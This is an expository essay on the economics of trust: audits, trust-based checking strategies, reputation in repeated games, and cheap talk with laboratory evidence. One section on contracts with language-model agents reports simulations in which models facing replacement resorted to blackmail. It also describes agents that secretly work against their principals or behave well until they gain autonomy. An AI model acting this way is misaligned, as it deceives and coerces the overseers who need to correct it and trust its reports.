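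His remedy requires an outsider who can keep some of the money. The three members could agree that each gets $10 if the total reaches $30, and that the outsider takes everything if it doesn't. A member who shirks then saves $4 and loses $10. Without the outsider the threat isn't credible, because a team that had produced $20 would rather share it than throw it away. But the outsider profits when the team fails, so the members have to trust the outsider not to cause a failure. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, found that the remedy doesn't generally work when members are risk-averse. He proposed a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one of them when output is low and keeps the money within the team.

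### Trust as checking less

Contracts and audits both require someone to collect evidence, which takes time and money. Some theorists think the purpose of trust is to save that time and money. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) models people who check a partner closely at first and then only occasionally. In the terms used here, checking less is trusting behaviour, which may or may not reflect a high expectation.

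Their players meet in a prisoner's dilemma that lasts about 50 rounds. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1 per round and mutual defection 0. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Finding out what the partner did costs 0.25. The model has five strategies:

- **Always cooperate** and **always defect** never check.
- **Tit-for-tat** cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, so it has to check every round.
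- **Trust-based cooperation** starts as tit-for-tat. Once the partner's cooperative moves outnumber the defections by three, it cooperates without checking in most rounds and checks with probability 0.25. If it discovers a defection, it goes back to tit-for-tat for good.
- **Trust-based defection** cooperates until the partner stops checking every round, and then always defects.

Over 50 rounds, two tit-for-tat players each earn 37.5 after paying for their checks. Two trust-based cooperators earn about 46 each because they check in only about 15 rounds. A trust-based defector facing a trust-based cooperator exploits its partner for about four rounds before a check exposes it, and ends with about 10. But if the cooperator checked one round in fifty, the defector would earn about 64, compared with 49 for a loyal partner. As with the audit, rare checks deter betrayal only if B has enough to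 lose, and here B would lose the value of the remaining cooperation.

Han and colleagues then simulated a population of 100 players who tended to copy those earning more. Trust-based cooperation was the most common strategy when each check reduced the checker's payoff by up to about 0.3. When the reduction was much larger, permanent defection became the most common. In games of about 20 rounds, multiplying all the payoffs by 1,000 made trust-based defection by far the most common strategy, since one betrayal was then worth more than the cooperation it ended. Trust-based cooperation returned when the games were longer. When checks reduced payoffs only slightly but trusting players rarely made them, adding the trust-based strategies reduced cooperation overall.

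*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) extended the model to games with less temptation, including the stag hunt, which has the same structure as the two scientists' choice about sharing their findings. Trust-based cooperation was common in the stag hunt too, but it hardly raised the level of cooperation. Once cooperation was established, players who always cooperated did well without checking anybody.

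This result changed when players sometimes made mistakes. If a tit-for-tat player defects by accident, a tit-for-tat partner retaliates, and the two can keep retaliating for many rounds. A trust-based cooperator often misses the accident because it isn't checking its partner's move. With mistakes, the trust-based strategies raised cooperation in all the games, and in the prisoner's dilemma they helped most when players erred in 2 to 3 per cent of their moves.

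These models explain why checking less can be worthwhile, but they make checking easier than it often is. A check always reveals what the partner did, whereas in the example game a player couldn't tell from the money what a zero meant. The models also fix the threshold of three and the checking rate, and a player who has lost trust never regains it. Perret and colleagues suggest that future models relax both assumptions. They also cite an experiment in which people checked less when information cost money, and less in later rounds.

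### When control reduces effort

Checking takes time or money, and it may also change how B feels about the job. *Distrust* (Falk and Kosfeld 2004, final version published 2006) reports an experiment in which the principal first decided whether to impose a minimum level of performance, and the agent then chose how well to perform. A selfish agent would do no more than required, so a principal who expected selfishness should have imposed the minimum. Most principals didn't, and agents were less motivated to perform well when principals did.

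James's model of the worker who minds breaking his word suggests that weak audits can do harm. In the example game, B rolls only if B's dislike of cheating is worth at least $4. An audit with an average penalty of $1 lowers that threshold to $3. But if being audited also makes everyone mind cheating $2 less, only those who started at $5 or more will still roll, and those who started between $4 and $5, who would have rolled without the audit, will not. An average penalty of $4 makes everyone roll, however little they mind cheating.

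The size of the effect varies across later experiments. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) report that several laboratory studies in different countries found people who dislike control, but that results differ on whether the lost motivation outweighs the benefits of control. They suspect that a country's institutions affect how its people react, but note that systematic evidence is lacking. An employer therefore can't be sure whether a check will backfire.

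### Contracts with language models

People now delegate work to AI agents built on language models, and these agents delegate parts of it to other agents. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that economists' models of hidden action and hidden type fit this situation. A supervising agent doesn't see everything its subordinates have read or done, and nobody can reliably read a model's reasons from its internal calculations. Full supervision might also take longer than doing the task, which would defeat the purpose of delegating.

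Hidden information is harmless if everyone has the same goal, so the argument also requires a conflict of interest. Rauba and colleagues cite tests in which models pursued goals nobody had given them, including simulations in which models facing replacement resorted to blackmail. They describe an agent that secretly works against its principal as a case of moral hazard, and one that behaves well until it has gained trust and autonomy as adverse selection, because it conceals its type. The second kind of agent behaves much like the trust-based defector, a comparison Perret and colleagues also draw.

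The diagnosis is useful, but many failures of language models don't involve a conflict of interest. If a model gives a wrong answer because it has learned something false, a bonus won't help. Kaltenpoth and Müller (2025), in *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models*, apply the same theory to firms that adopt a model, and their examples include invented facts and biased answers. They sensibly recommend that firms test models before choosing one and check their output afterwards.

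Even where goals conflict, it is unclear what would count as a bonus for a language model. Rauba and colleagues illustrate bonuses with a miner who works hard once the employer offers $100 for finding gold, which raises the employer's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433. The offer works because the miner wants money. Rauba and colleagues answer doubts about whether language models are rational by saying that developers train them to optimise an objective. But a model trained with rewards doesn't necessarily seek rewards when people use it. Training is more like changing B's type than offering B a contract. It can also go wrong as the sales targets at Wells Fargo did, by reinforcing whatever produces the measured result.

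Rauba and colleagues concede that the notion of a contract is ill-defined here. The participation constraint assumes that B could decline and do something else, but a language model has no other job, and its operator normally decides whether it takes part. The penalty in an audit assumes that B has something to lose, but a model owns no money, and a fine imposed after it has finished a task may not affect anything it does next.

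An operator could instead threaten to shut a model down, retrain it or withdraw its permissions. Such a threat affects the model's choices only if the model acts as though it prefers to avoid these outcomes. If it does, the threat may also give it a reason to hide what it has done, and so could create the conflict of interest it was meant to control. In the simulations that Rauba and colleagues cite, the prospect of replacement was one trigger for the bad behaviour.

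Both constraints make sense for the company that develops or operates the model, because it has assets and can turn down a contract. A penalty of 4/q gives the company a reason to supply a model that will do what A relies on. The company must then find out whether its model will do so, and it can't find out by offering the model $4.80.

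## When does a good record justify trust?

If A and B expect to meet again, B may honour A's trust in order to keep it. A may also learn something about B's type from B's past conduct. People rarely separate these two reasons for relying on a good record. Fear of losing future trust can make B roll even if everyone knows that B is selfish, whereas evidence that B is decent can justify A's trust even if they will never deal with each other again.

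### Fear of losing future trust

Suppose A and B play the example game repeatedly, with no known last round, and A can see whether B rolled. A chooses In every round until B fails to roll, then chooses Out in every round after that. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. The discount factor, δ, is what a dollar in the next round is worth to B now. It may be below 1 because B is impatient or because there may not be a next round.

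A B who always rolls gets $10 a round, which is worth 10/(1 − δ) in total. A B who abuses A's trust gets $14 now and $5 in every later round. Rolling is at least as good if

10/(1 − δ) ≥ 14 + 5δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 4/9, or about 0.444. If B is perfectly patient, a 44.4% chance of another round is therefore enough to make a selfish B roll.

A's threat is credible. Once B has abused A's trust, A expects B never to roll again and B expects A never to go In again, so neither gains by doing anything else. The same is true if they start out with those expectations, so Out and Don't Roll in every round is also an equilibrium. Repetition therefore makes trust possible but doesn't guarantee it.

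In many relationships, A sees only the financial result, not what the other player did. *Checking and Temporal Embeddedness in Indefinitely and Finitely Repeated Asymmetric Trust Games* (Dirkmaat, 2010) gives the example of John, who hires William to invest his inheritance but can't tell whether a poor return is due to William's laziness or a bad market.

Suppose A stops trusting B for good at the first payment of zero. Let W be what B expects to earn, above the $5 a round from Out, for as long as A still trusts B. Rolling earns B an extra $5 now and keeps A's trust with probability 5/6, so W = 5 + (5/6)δW, or

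W = 5/(1 − 5δ/6).

If B doesn't roll, B earns an extra $9 now but nothing afterwards, because not rolling always produces a zero. B therefore rolls if W is at least 9, which requires δ ≥ 8/15 (about 0.533). B needs more patience than before because even an honest B will eventually lose A's trust.

That happens after six rounds on average, when the die first comes up one. B rolls in this equilibrium, so A knows the zero was bad luck. A has to walk away anyway, for the same reason that A had to withhold the bonus after a failure.

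A milder punishment can waste less. Edward Green and Robert Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) studies a cartel whose members see the market price but not one another's output. A low price may mean that somebody cheated or that demand was weak. In the model, members respond with a price war of limited length, then cooperate again. In the example game, A could choose Out for a few rounds after each zero. With δ at 0.9, one round is too short to deter B, but two are enough.

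| What A sees | What A does after abuse or a zero | Value of the relationship to B, above Out |
|---|---|---|
| B's action | Out for good | $50 |
| Only the money | Out for good | $20 |
| Only the money | Out for two rounds | $39 |

A's average gains equal B's if A is equally patient. With the two-round punishment, A trusts B in about three-quarters of rounds, and B always rolls when trusted.

### When both know the last round

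All of this depends on the players not knowing which round is the last. If A and B know that they will play exactly ten rounds, a selfish B won't roll in the tenth, because A has no later round in which to respond. A will therefore choose Out in the tenth round whatever happens before it, so B has no reason to roll in the ninth either. The same reasoning applies back to the first round, so A never trusts B.

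The economist Reinhard Selten described a puzzle about a chain store facing a series of competitors. The store can deter later competitors by fighting the early ones, but backward induction implies that it should never fight. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, solved the puzzle by adding a small probability that the store enjoys fighting. The competitors know every earlier move but not which type of store they face. Even a store that dislikes fighting will then fight early on, because giving in would reveal its type.

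Their argument also works for trust if a reliable B, who always rolls, takes the place of the store that enjoys fighting. A believes that B is reliable with probability p. In this version, A can see B's actions, and B values money equally in every round. A goes In if the chance that B rolls is above the trust threshold of 0.5.

In the last round a selfish B doesn't roll, so A goes In only if p is above 0.5.

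With two rounds left, rolling costs a selfish B $4 but may persuade A to go In again, which would earn B $14 instead of $5. If p is above 0.5, A will go In again unless B has abused A's trust, so a selfish B rolls. If p is below 0.5, a selfish B can't always roll in equilibrium. A would learn nothing from a roll and would choose Out in the last round, so B would have given up $4 for no gain. A selfish B can't always abuse A's trust either, because A would then take a roll as proof that B was reliable and go In again, so a selfish B would do better to roll.

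So a selfish B rolls with the probability in between at which a roll raises A's belief to exactly 0.5. By Bayes' rule, that belief is p divided by the total probability of a roll, so the total probability must be 2p. A goes In if 2p is above 0.5, which means p is above 0.25.

With three rounds left, a roll has to raise A's belief to 0.25, so the total probability of a roll is 4p and A goes In if p is above 0.125. Each extra round halves the requirement. With n rounds left, A trusts B if

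p > 0.5ⁿ.

With five rounds left, the threshold is about 3%, so a 5% chance that B is reliable is enough. Kreps and Wilson call it remarkable that a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough when more than ten rounds remain.

The table shows a game in which p starts at 5%. In each row, A has gone In and B has rolled in every earlier round.

| Rounds left | A's belief that B is reliable | Chance that A goes In | Chance that a selfish B rolls |
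|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 5% | 100% | 79% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 44% | 47% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 44% | 43% |
| 2 | 25% | 44% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 44% | 0% |

In the last four rounds, A is indifferent and goes In with probability 4/9. This makes a selfish B indifferent in the round before, because immediate abuse pays $4, which is also the expected value of a 4/9 chance of $9 in the next round. If A chooses Out, A learns nothing while the requirement keeps rising, so A chooses Out for the rest of the game. A also stops trusting B after any abuse.

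In a game of 100 rounds, A would see B roll 95 times in a row and still think it 95% likely that B was selfish. Both types of B roll in those rounds, so the record is no evidence of which type B is. A is still right to rely on B, because a selfish B has a reputation to protect. The record only becomes evidence near the end, when a selfish B might not have rolled.

If A is certain that B is selfish, B knows that A is certain, and so on, then p is zero and trust disappears, however long the game is. But this is a demanding assumption. Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with observing that reputation can matter even if every competitor knows the store's true type, provided that they aren't sure the others know. In the trust game, a B who has fooled nobody might still roll because some As believe that other As may have been fooled.

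### Lenders and borrowers in the laboratory

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, tested the theory with a lending game in which one borrower faced eight lenders, one per round, and everybody knew what had happened in earlier rounds. Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, gives the payoffs for one version in the laboratory's currency. A lender got 40 for a loan that the borrower repaid, lost 100 if the borrower defaulted, and got 10 for not lending. An ordinary borrower got 60 for repaying, 150 for defaulting and 10 without a loan. The other 33 per cent of borrowers in this version had payoffs that made repaying the best choice. Lenders knew the percentage but not which kind of borrower they faced.

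A lender stood to gain 30 if the borrower repaid or lose 110 if the borrower defaulted, so the trust threshold was 110/140, or about 0.786. With n rounds left, a lender should lend if the chance that the borrower is reliable is above 0.786ⁿ. The theory therefore predicts that ordinary borrowers always repay in the first three rounds and sometimes default from the fourth.

After playing the eight-round game many times, people behaved roughly as the theory predicts. Ordinary borrowers repaid early on, and defaults became more common almost steadily as the end approached. But borrowers repaid more often and began to default later than the theory predicts, and some lenders lent to borrowers who had already defaulted.

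Camerer and Weigelt could explain the extra repayments by assuming lenders believed that about 17 per cent of the borrowers with a reason to default would repay anyway. They called this a "homemade" prior because the lenders brought it to the experiment themselves. In the version above, it raises the starting belief from 33 to 44 per cent and moves the first defaults from the fourth round to the fifth. Much the same figure fitted versions in which 10 per cent or none of the borrowers were reliable. The agreement is impressive, but Schmidt points out that each estimate used data only from the round in which defaults first became common.

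Schmidt describes a harder test by Neral and Ochs (1992), who made default less profitable for borrowers. In the theory, ordinary borrowers default just often enough to keep lenders indifferent, so how often they default depends on the lenders' payoffs, not their own. The change should therefore leave borrowers' behaviour unchanged and, oddly, make lenders lend less. Schmidt reports that both predictions failed, which a homemade prior can't explain.

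Schmidt considered a different fix, in which everyone believes that moves sometimes go wrong by accident, as when a cheque gets lost in the post. A lender might then forgive a default if the borrower had a good record but not if the record was poor. Models with errors or homemade priors often fitted a single experiment well, but the amount of error or prior belief needed to fit the data varied between experimental designs.

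Camerer, Ho and Chong (2000), in *Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games*, proposed that people learn from experience which choices earn more, and that some players realise this and teach the others. On this account, a borrower who repays is teaching lenders to lend, and doesn't need to work out what they believe about borrowers' types. The account predicted behaviour better than a version of the type-based theory that allowed for mistakes.

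The experiments support the broad prediction that people with a reason to cheat will behave well while they have a reputation to protect, and worse towards the end. They give much less support to the exact probabilities. So an A who relies on someone's good record should worry about the last few rounds, but shouldn't rely on the table above to predict when the abuse will begin.

### How reputations fade

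In Kreps and Wilson's model, a single bad act reveals B's type. In the example game, a zero may be bad luck, which protects reliable Bs but also makes selfish ones harder to detect. If A were so confident in B that zeros hardly affected A's trust, B could occasionally skip the roll and A would put the zero down to bad luck.

B can't do this for ever. Suppose a selfish B rolls in 90 per cent of rounds. A then receives nothing in 25 per cent of rounds, compared with about 17 per cent if B always rolls. A single zero doesn't prove that B failed to roll. But if A initially thought B was equally likely to be this selfish type or one who always rolls, then after 75 successes and 25 zeros A would put the chance that B always rolls at only about 10 per cent.

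In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson (2004) proved that, under fairly broad conditions, a player whose actions others see only through noise can't permanently maintain a false reputation for behaviour that goes against its short-run interest. If the player keeps behaving well, others become sure that it will, which tempts it to exploit them. If it does exploit them, they gradually learn from its record that the reputation is false. The theorem concerns the very long run, and a false reputation may be profitable for years before it fades. Even after A works out that B is selfish, A may keep trusting B if δ is high enough for B to fear losing A's business.

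### When a good B behaves badly

Although a concern for reputation made B behave better in the earlier examples, *Bad Reputation* (Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki, 2003) describes a case in which it makes an honest B behave worse. A motorist takes a car to a mechanic, who can see whether it needs a new engine or only a tune-up. An honest mechanic wants to do the right repair, while a dishonest one always replaces the engine. Later motorists learn which repairs the mechanic did, but not which repairs the cars needed.

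Suppose half the cars need new engines and motorists think there is a 10 per cent chance that the mechanic is dishonest. Even if the mechanic is honest, replacing one engine raises that suspicion to 18 per cent, and two more replacements raise it to 31 and then 47 per cent. If motorists are about to stop coming, an honest mechanic is better off doing a tune-up even on a car that needs an engine, because a dishonest mechanic would never do one. But the car's owner can foresee this and stays away. The mechanic therefore loses customers sooner, and so has a reason to start refusing engine replacements sooner. If the mechanic cares enough about future business, hardly anyone uses the garage, even though the mechanic is probably honest and would like to help.

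The problem occurs because the act that protects the mechanic's reputation harms the customer. It doesn't occur in the example game, where rolling helps A and also helps B's reputation. It can occur with a doctor who avoids a necessary operation because it looks suspicious, or with anyone else whose right action sometimes looks like the wrong one.

### High stakes and small beginnings

A record of honesty in small matters may also be a poor guide to large ones. Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models a decision-maker who relies on an adviser without knowing whether the adviser is a friend with the same interests or an enemy with opposite ones. After each decision, the decision-maker learns whether the advice was true. An enemy can gain by telling the truth about minor matters, because this builds the credibility needed to deceive the decision-maker about something important.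 The decision-maker stops listening after one lie, so the enemy waits to lie until the stakes are high enough.

The endlessly repeated example game has a similar weak point. With δ at 0.9 and visible actions, A's future trust is worth $45 to a selfish B. B would gain only $4 by abusing it at ordinary stakes, so B rolls. If the stakes in one round are unexpectedly k times as large, B would gain $4k by abusing A's trust, and does so if k is above 11.25, even after a thousand honest rounds at ordinary stakes.

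A might still benefit from starting with small stakes and raising them gradually. Joel Watson's *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999) studies partners who are unsure of each other's motives. If they start with little at risk, those who intend to cheat may do so before the stakes are high. Katuščák and Slemrod's *Trust and Trustworthiness in an Economy with Heterogeneous Individuals* (2006) cites Watson's and Sobel's work as showing how trust builds when partners commit small amounts first. James Andreoni and Larry Samuelson (2006) found that pairs playing a two-round prisoner's dilemma earned most when about a third of the total stakes came in the first round.

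If the stakes rise too fast, an impatient B may wait to abuse A's trust until A has the most to lose. Suppose B has a δ of 0.3, too low for B to roll in the endlessly repeated game at constant stakes. If the stakes are multiplied by g each round, each dollar at stake today becomes g dollars in the next round, so B acts as if the discount factor were δ × g. With stakes growing by 20 per cent a round, that is 0.36, still below the threshold of 0.444, so B abuses A's trust at once, when A has little to lose. With stakes growing by 50 per cent a round, it is 0.45, so B rolls until the stakes stop growing and then abuses A's trust.

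### Who sees the record?

A record can influence B's behaviour only if B's future partners are likely to see it. Katuščák and Slemrod model a large population in which people meet at random to do business. Successful pairs may stay together, but any dishonesty breaks up a pair. Some people who have cheated still have clean records, so everyone with a clean record shares a group reputation.

Suppose 60 per cent of strangers are honest and the rest have cheated before. If half the cheats have a visible mark against them, a clean record raises the chance that a stranger is honest from 60 to 75 per cent. If only one cheat in ten has one, the chance rises to 62.5 per cent.

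In Katuščák and Slemrod's model, greater willingness to trust people with clean records encourages honesty only if past conduct is visible enough. Strangers' trust then benefits honest people and hardly helps known cheats. When past conduct is mostly hidden, greater trust generally makes people less honest. Cheats keep losing their partners while honest pairs stay together, so cheats meet new people more often and benefit more when strangers are trusting. If every pair broke up after one round and nobody could see past conduct, greater trust would help honest people and cheats equally.

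How far a good record justifies trust also depends on what B was free to do while building it. *Monitoring and Reputation* (1991) describes new borrowers who start with bank loans and later borrow directly from investors. The bank monitors them, and their credit record then helps to predict how they will behave when nobody is monitoring. But a record earned under very strict checks may reveal little about B. If an audit makes everyone roll, a clean record doesn't separate the honest from the selfish. Under the weaker audit, with an average penalty of $1, a clean record in a single round would rule out people who mind cheating by less than $3, but not those who mind it by $3 to $4, who would cheat once the audits stopped.

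### Buying a good name

Fear of losing future trust can't restrain a B who is about to retire, unless B can sell the reputation. Kreps proposed this explanation of firms' reputations in the 1990 chapter that introduced the binary trust game. *Kreps (1990)* (2016), a set of online study notes on the chapter, sets out the argument. Each seller works for one period and can buy an established name. Customers trust a seller only if no owner of the name has abused trust before. A seller who honours their trust can sell the name at the end of the period, but abusing it makes the name worthless.

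In the example game, suppose each B plays one round and sells the name to the next B one round later for the price B paid. Abuse gains B $4 but destroys the name, so to deter abuse the resale price must be worth at least $4 in today's money, which means a price of at least 4/δ. A buyer earns an extra $5 from being trusted and gets the price back a round later, so the buyer will pay at most 5/(1 − δ). With δ at 0.9, any price from $4.44 to $50 works. A workable price exists whenever δ is at least 0.444, the same condition as for a single B who plays forever.

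If A sees only the money and abandons the name the first time the payoff is zero, the name's resale value must be at least $4.80 to make B roll, the same as the smallest bonus that would do so. An honest owner then has a one-in-six chance of losing the name to bad luck.

A name of this kind gives A no information about its current owner's character. Even if every owner is selfish, A can trust them because each has paid for a name whose value would be destroyed by abusing that trust. The notes list several objections. For example, honouring trust never improves the reputation, and there are other equilibria in which nobody trusts anyone. The equilibrium with trust is also fragile, since the name is valuable only because customers believe in it. If they stopped, the name would lose its resale value, its owner would have no reason to roll, and customers would be right not to trust it.

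## When does a stated intention carry information?

If A has no record of B's conduct, A can still ask what B plans to do. Game theorists call B's answer cheap talk if giving it has no direct effect on B's payoff, it doesn't bind B, and A can't verify it. Some economists conclude that nobody should believe cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin (1996) reply in *Cheap Talk* that a listener who believes a lie will often do something that is bad for the liar too.

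In Farrell and Rabin's "Cheap Talk", a firm called Rayco is hiring Sally for either a demanding job or an easy one. She knows whether her ability is high or low, but Rayco doesn't. If she would be bored in the easy job with high ability and overwhelmed in the demanding job with low ability, she tells the truth and Rayco can believe her. But if the demanding job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, she will always claim high ability, and Rayco learns nothing.

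### Why messages become vague

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that a speaker whose interests partly agree with the listener's will, in equilibrium, divide the possible facts into ranges and report only which range the truth is in.

Suppose Sally's ability, t, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and Rayco chooses the difficulty of her job, y. Rayco wants y to equal t and loses (y − t)². Sally wants a slightly harder job because harder jobs pay more. Her ideal y is t + b, and she loses (y − t − b)². Both of them know that b is 0.1.

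Exact claims can't work here. If Rayco took Sally at her word, a Sally with an ability of 0.4 would claim 0.5. If Rayco subtracted 0.1 from every claim, she would claim 0.6, and so on.

Suppose Sally says only "low" or "high", and Rayco takes "low" to mean below 0.3. If she says "low", Rayco expects an ability of 0.15 on average and sets y at 0.15. If she says "high", Rayco sets y at 0.65. A Sally with an ability of 0.2 wants a job at 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so she says "low". Her only possible lie, "high", would get her a job too far above the one she wants. A Sally with an ability of exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, halfway between the two jobs, so no other cutoff would work.

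The same reasoning limits the number of ranges. At every cutoff, the job Sally wants has to be halfway between the midpoints of the ranges on either side, which makes each range 4b longer than the one below it. If b is 0.1, two ranges fit between 0 and 1, with lengths of 0.3 and 0.7. Three ranges don't fit, because the upper two would have to be longer than 0.4 and 0.8, which together exceed 1.

| How far Sally wants to exaggerate (b) | Most ranges she can report | Reduction in Rayco's average squared error |
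|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0% |

What Sally says is true but becomes vaguer as her interests move away from Rayco's, and once b reaches 0.25, Rayco learns nothing from it. The vagueness leads Rayco to make errors that hurt them both equally, so before learning her ability, Sally would choose the equilibrium with the most ranges. Crawford and Sobel's theorem covers a much wider class of cases than this one. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected errors in its proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, but the theorem still holds.

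Every cheap-talk game also has a "babbling equilibrium", in which nobody listens. If Rayco ignores whatever Sally says, she may as well talk at random, and if she talks at random, Rayco is right to ignore her. This equilibrium exists even when Sally has no reason to lie, so the theory alone can't guarantee that talk will work. Farrell and Rabin think babbling is absurd between people who share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. They argue that people usually start from the ordinary meaning of a remark and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

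### Talk about what one will do

Sally's ability is fixed before she speaks, but a speaker can still change a plan, and the listener's reaction may give her a reason to do so. Farrell and Rabin therefore ask whether a statement of intention is self-committing and whether it is self-signalling. It is self-committing if the speaker does best by carrying it out once the listener believes it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it if and only if it is true.

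A stated intention can be informative when the speaker would want to carry it out if believed, and would want it believed only if it were true. Suppose Susan and Roberto want to eat together, and their town has three good restaurants and a poor one by the station. Each gets 3 if they meet at a good restaurant and 1 if they meet at the station. A diner who eats alone gets 0 at a good restaurant and −2 at the station. Susan says she is going to the second good restaurant. If Roberto believes her, he will go there, so she will want to go there too. If she were going somewhere else, she wouldn't want him to believe her, because she would miss him. Roberto can therefore rely on what she says even though she has promised nothing and he knows nothing about her character.

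Suppose B says "I will roll" in the example game. If A believes it and goes In, a selfish B gets $14 by not rolling and $10 by rolling, so the statement isn't self-committing. It isn't self-signalling either, because B gains from being believed whether or not the statement is true. If A believes it, B gets $10 instead of $5 when planning to roll, and $14 instead of $5 when planning not to.

If A is unsure of B's type, A still learns nothing from hearing "I will roll". Suppose again that 60 per cent of Bs mind cheating enough to roll. The statement is self-committing for them, but the other 40 per cent will make it too, so A's trust stays at 0.6. A could safely believe a B who said "I won't roll", but no B has any reason to say so. This reasoning assumes that saying "I will roll" doesn't itself make B more willing to roll, although some people do keep promises that nobody can enforce.

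If A and B repeat the game indefinitely and A can see B's actions, B might say "I will roll for as long as you go In". This statement is self-committing if B's discount factor is at least 4/9, because B then does better by keeping A's trust. It still isn't self-signalling, because a B who plans to take the $14 and leave also wants A to go In. Farrell and Rabin make the same observation about a firm that invites its rival to restrict output. Talk could still help the players coordinate, since the repeated game has one equilibrium with trust and another without it.

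### Aumann's stag hunt

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that a statement can't convey anything if it is self-committing but not self-signalling. Farrell and Rabin retell his example as a hunt, in which Artemis and Calliope each choose between hunting stag, which takes two people, and hunting rabbits. Artemis's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
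|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

It is an equilibrium for both hunters to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt rabbits. Compared with hunting rabbits, hunting stag gains a hunter 1 if the other hunts stag and loses her 7 if the other doesn't, so the trust threshold is 7/8.

Artemis's statement "I will hunt stag" is self-committing because, if Calliope believes it, she will hunt stag, and Artemis then does better hunting stag (9) than rabbits (8). But even if Artemis plans to hunt rabbits, she wants Calliope to hunt stag, because without competition for the rabbits she gets 8 instead of 7. She would therefore say the same thing whatever she planned. Aumann concluded that even an agreement to hunt stag conveys no information about what the two will do.

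Joseph Farrell answered this argument in 1988, before Aumann published it. He thought it mattered when the speaker decides. If Artemis chooses before she speaks, Aumann's criticism is compelling, because she gains by lying if she has settled on rabbits. If she speaks before choosing, she has no settled plan to lie about, and her best choice is to hunt stag if Calliope believes her. Farrell himself said only that this second case was unclear, and the reasoning depends on Artemis being confident that Calliope will believe her.

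### What players do with messages

*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) tested both arguments with 252 people in Barcelona. They played games like Aumann's for ten rounds, with a new random pairing each round. In each pair, one player could hand the other a written statement of intention. Some senders wrote the message before choosing an action, while others had to choose first. Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma to check whether people were simply reluctant to go back on what they had written.

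| Game | Senders who announced cooperation | Of these, senders who cooperated | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, no message | – | – | 16% |
| Stag hunt, message then action | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| Stag hunt, action then message | 82% | 57% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message then action | 79% | 10% | 2% |

When senders stated their intention before choosing, almost all of them announced stag and hunted it, and so did their partners. The results hardly changed when Charness cut the payoff for hunting stag alone from 50 points to zero. In the prisoner's dilemma, where "I will cooperate" is neither self-committing nor self-signalling, most senders lied and their partners seldom believed them.

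The effect of reversing the order is less certain. Of the six groups that had to choose before writing, two cooperated almost throughout, two soon gave up, and two were still mixed at the end. On the strictest statistical test, Charness couldn't distinguish these groups from players who had no messages. The result fits Farrell's distinction, but Charness sees no obvious theoretical reason for the order to matter, and suggests that choosing first may make people think harder about the sender's motive.

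*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) reports an experiment in Manchester that gives Aumann's argument more support. Both players typed their intentions before choosing between a cooperative option and a safe one. If both cooperated, each earned 1,000 points, and a player who cooperated alone earned nothing. In one game the safe option always gave 800 points, so a player who meant to play safe was unaffected by the other's choice and had no reason to lie. When both players announced cooperation, both then cooperated in 137 of 148 cases. In another game the safe option gave 900 points if the other player cooperated and 700 if not, so a player who meant to play safe gained by persuading the other to cooperate, which is Aumann's reason to lie. When both announced cooperation in this game, both followed through in only 32 of 130 cases, although communication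 still raised the share of all rounds in which both cooperated from 5.5 to 18.5 per cent.

Charness then gave people in Barcelona the payoffs from this second game, again with only one player sending a message. The sender announced cooperation in all 120 rounds, and both players cooperated in 101 of them. So the payoffs alone can't explain the broken agreements in Manchester. The two experiments differed in their participants, in whether they used paper or computers, and in whether one player or both could send messages. Agranov's survey *Communication in Games* suggests that the number of senders may partly explain the difference, since messages in stag hunts help reliably when one player sends them but less consistently when both do. Talk helps much less when only one player stands to gain from the better outcome.

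People can also be too cautious in what they announce. Clark and colleagues tried a game in which "I will cooperate" was both self-committing and self-signalling, because a player who meant to play safe preferred the other to play safe too. Players honoured 18 of 25 agreements to cooperate. But about half of all announcements were for the safe option, and credible talk let these players agree on the worse equilibrium. Two players who both played safe got 900 each, not far below the 1,000 for cooperating.

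Ellingsen and Östling's *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* explains why talk works in stag hunts by assuming that people reason only a step or two ahead and tell the truth when they have nothing to gain by lying. The simplest player in the model picks an action at random and announces it honestly. A player who reasons one step ahead assumes her partner is of this kind, so she believes what he announces. A sender who reasons two steps ahead expects her partner to believe her, so she announces stag and hunts it, since that gives her 9 instead of 8. The model seems to add the confidence that was missing from Farrell's answer to Aumann.

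In the example game, however, the same chain of reasoning leads a selfish B to say "I will roll" and then not roll. Whether credulous listeners help an honest or a dishonest speaker depends on the game. In an experiment with eight games, Ellingsen, Östling and Wengström (2018, *How does communication affect beliefs in one-shot games with complete information?*) found that players used statements of intention both to coordinate and to deceive, and that these statements changed their partners' beliefs.

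### Paying to be believed

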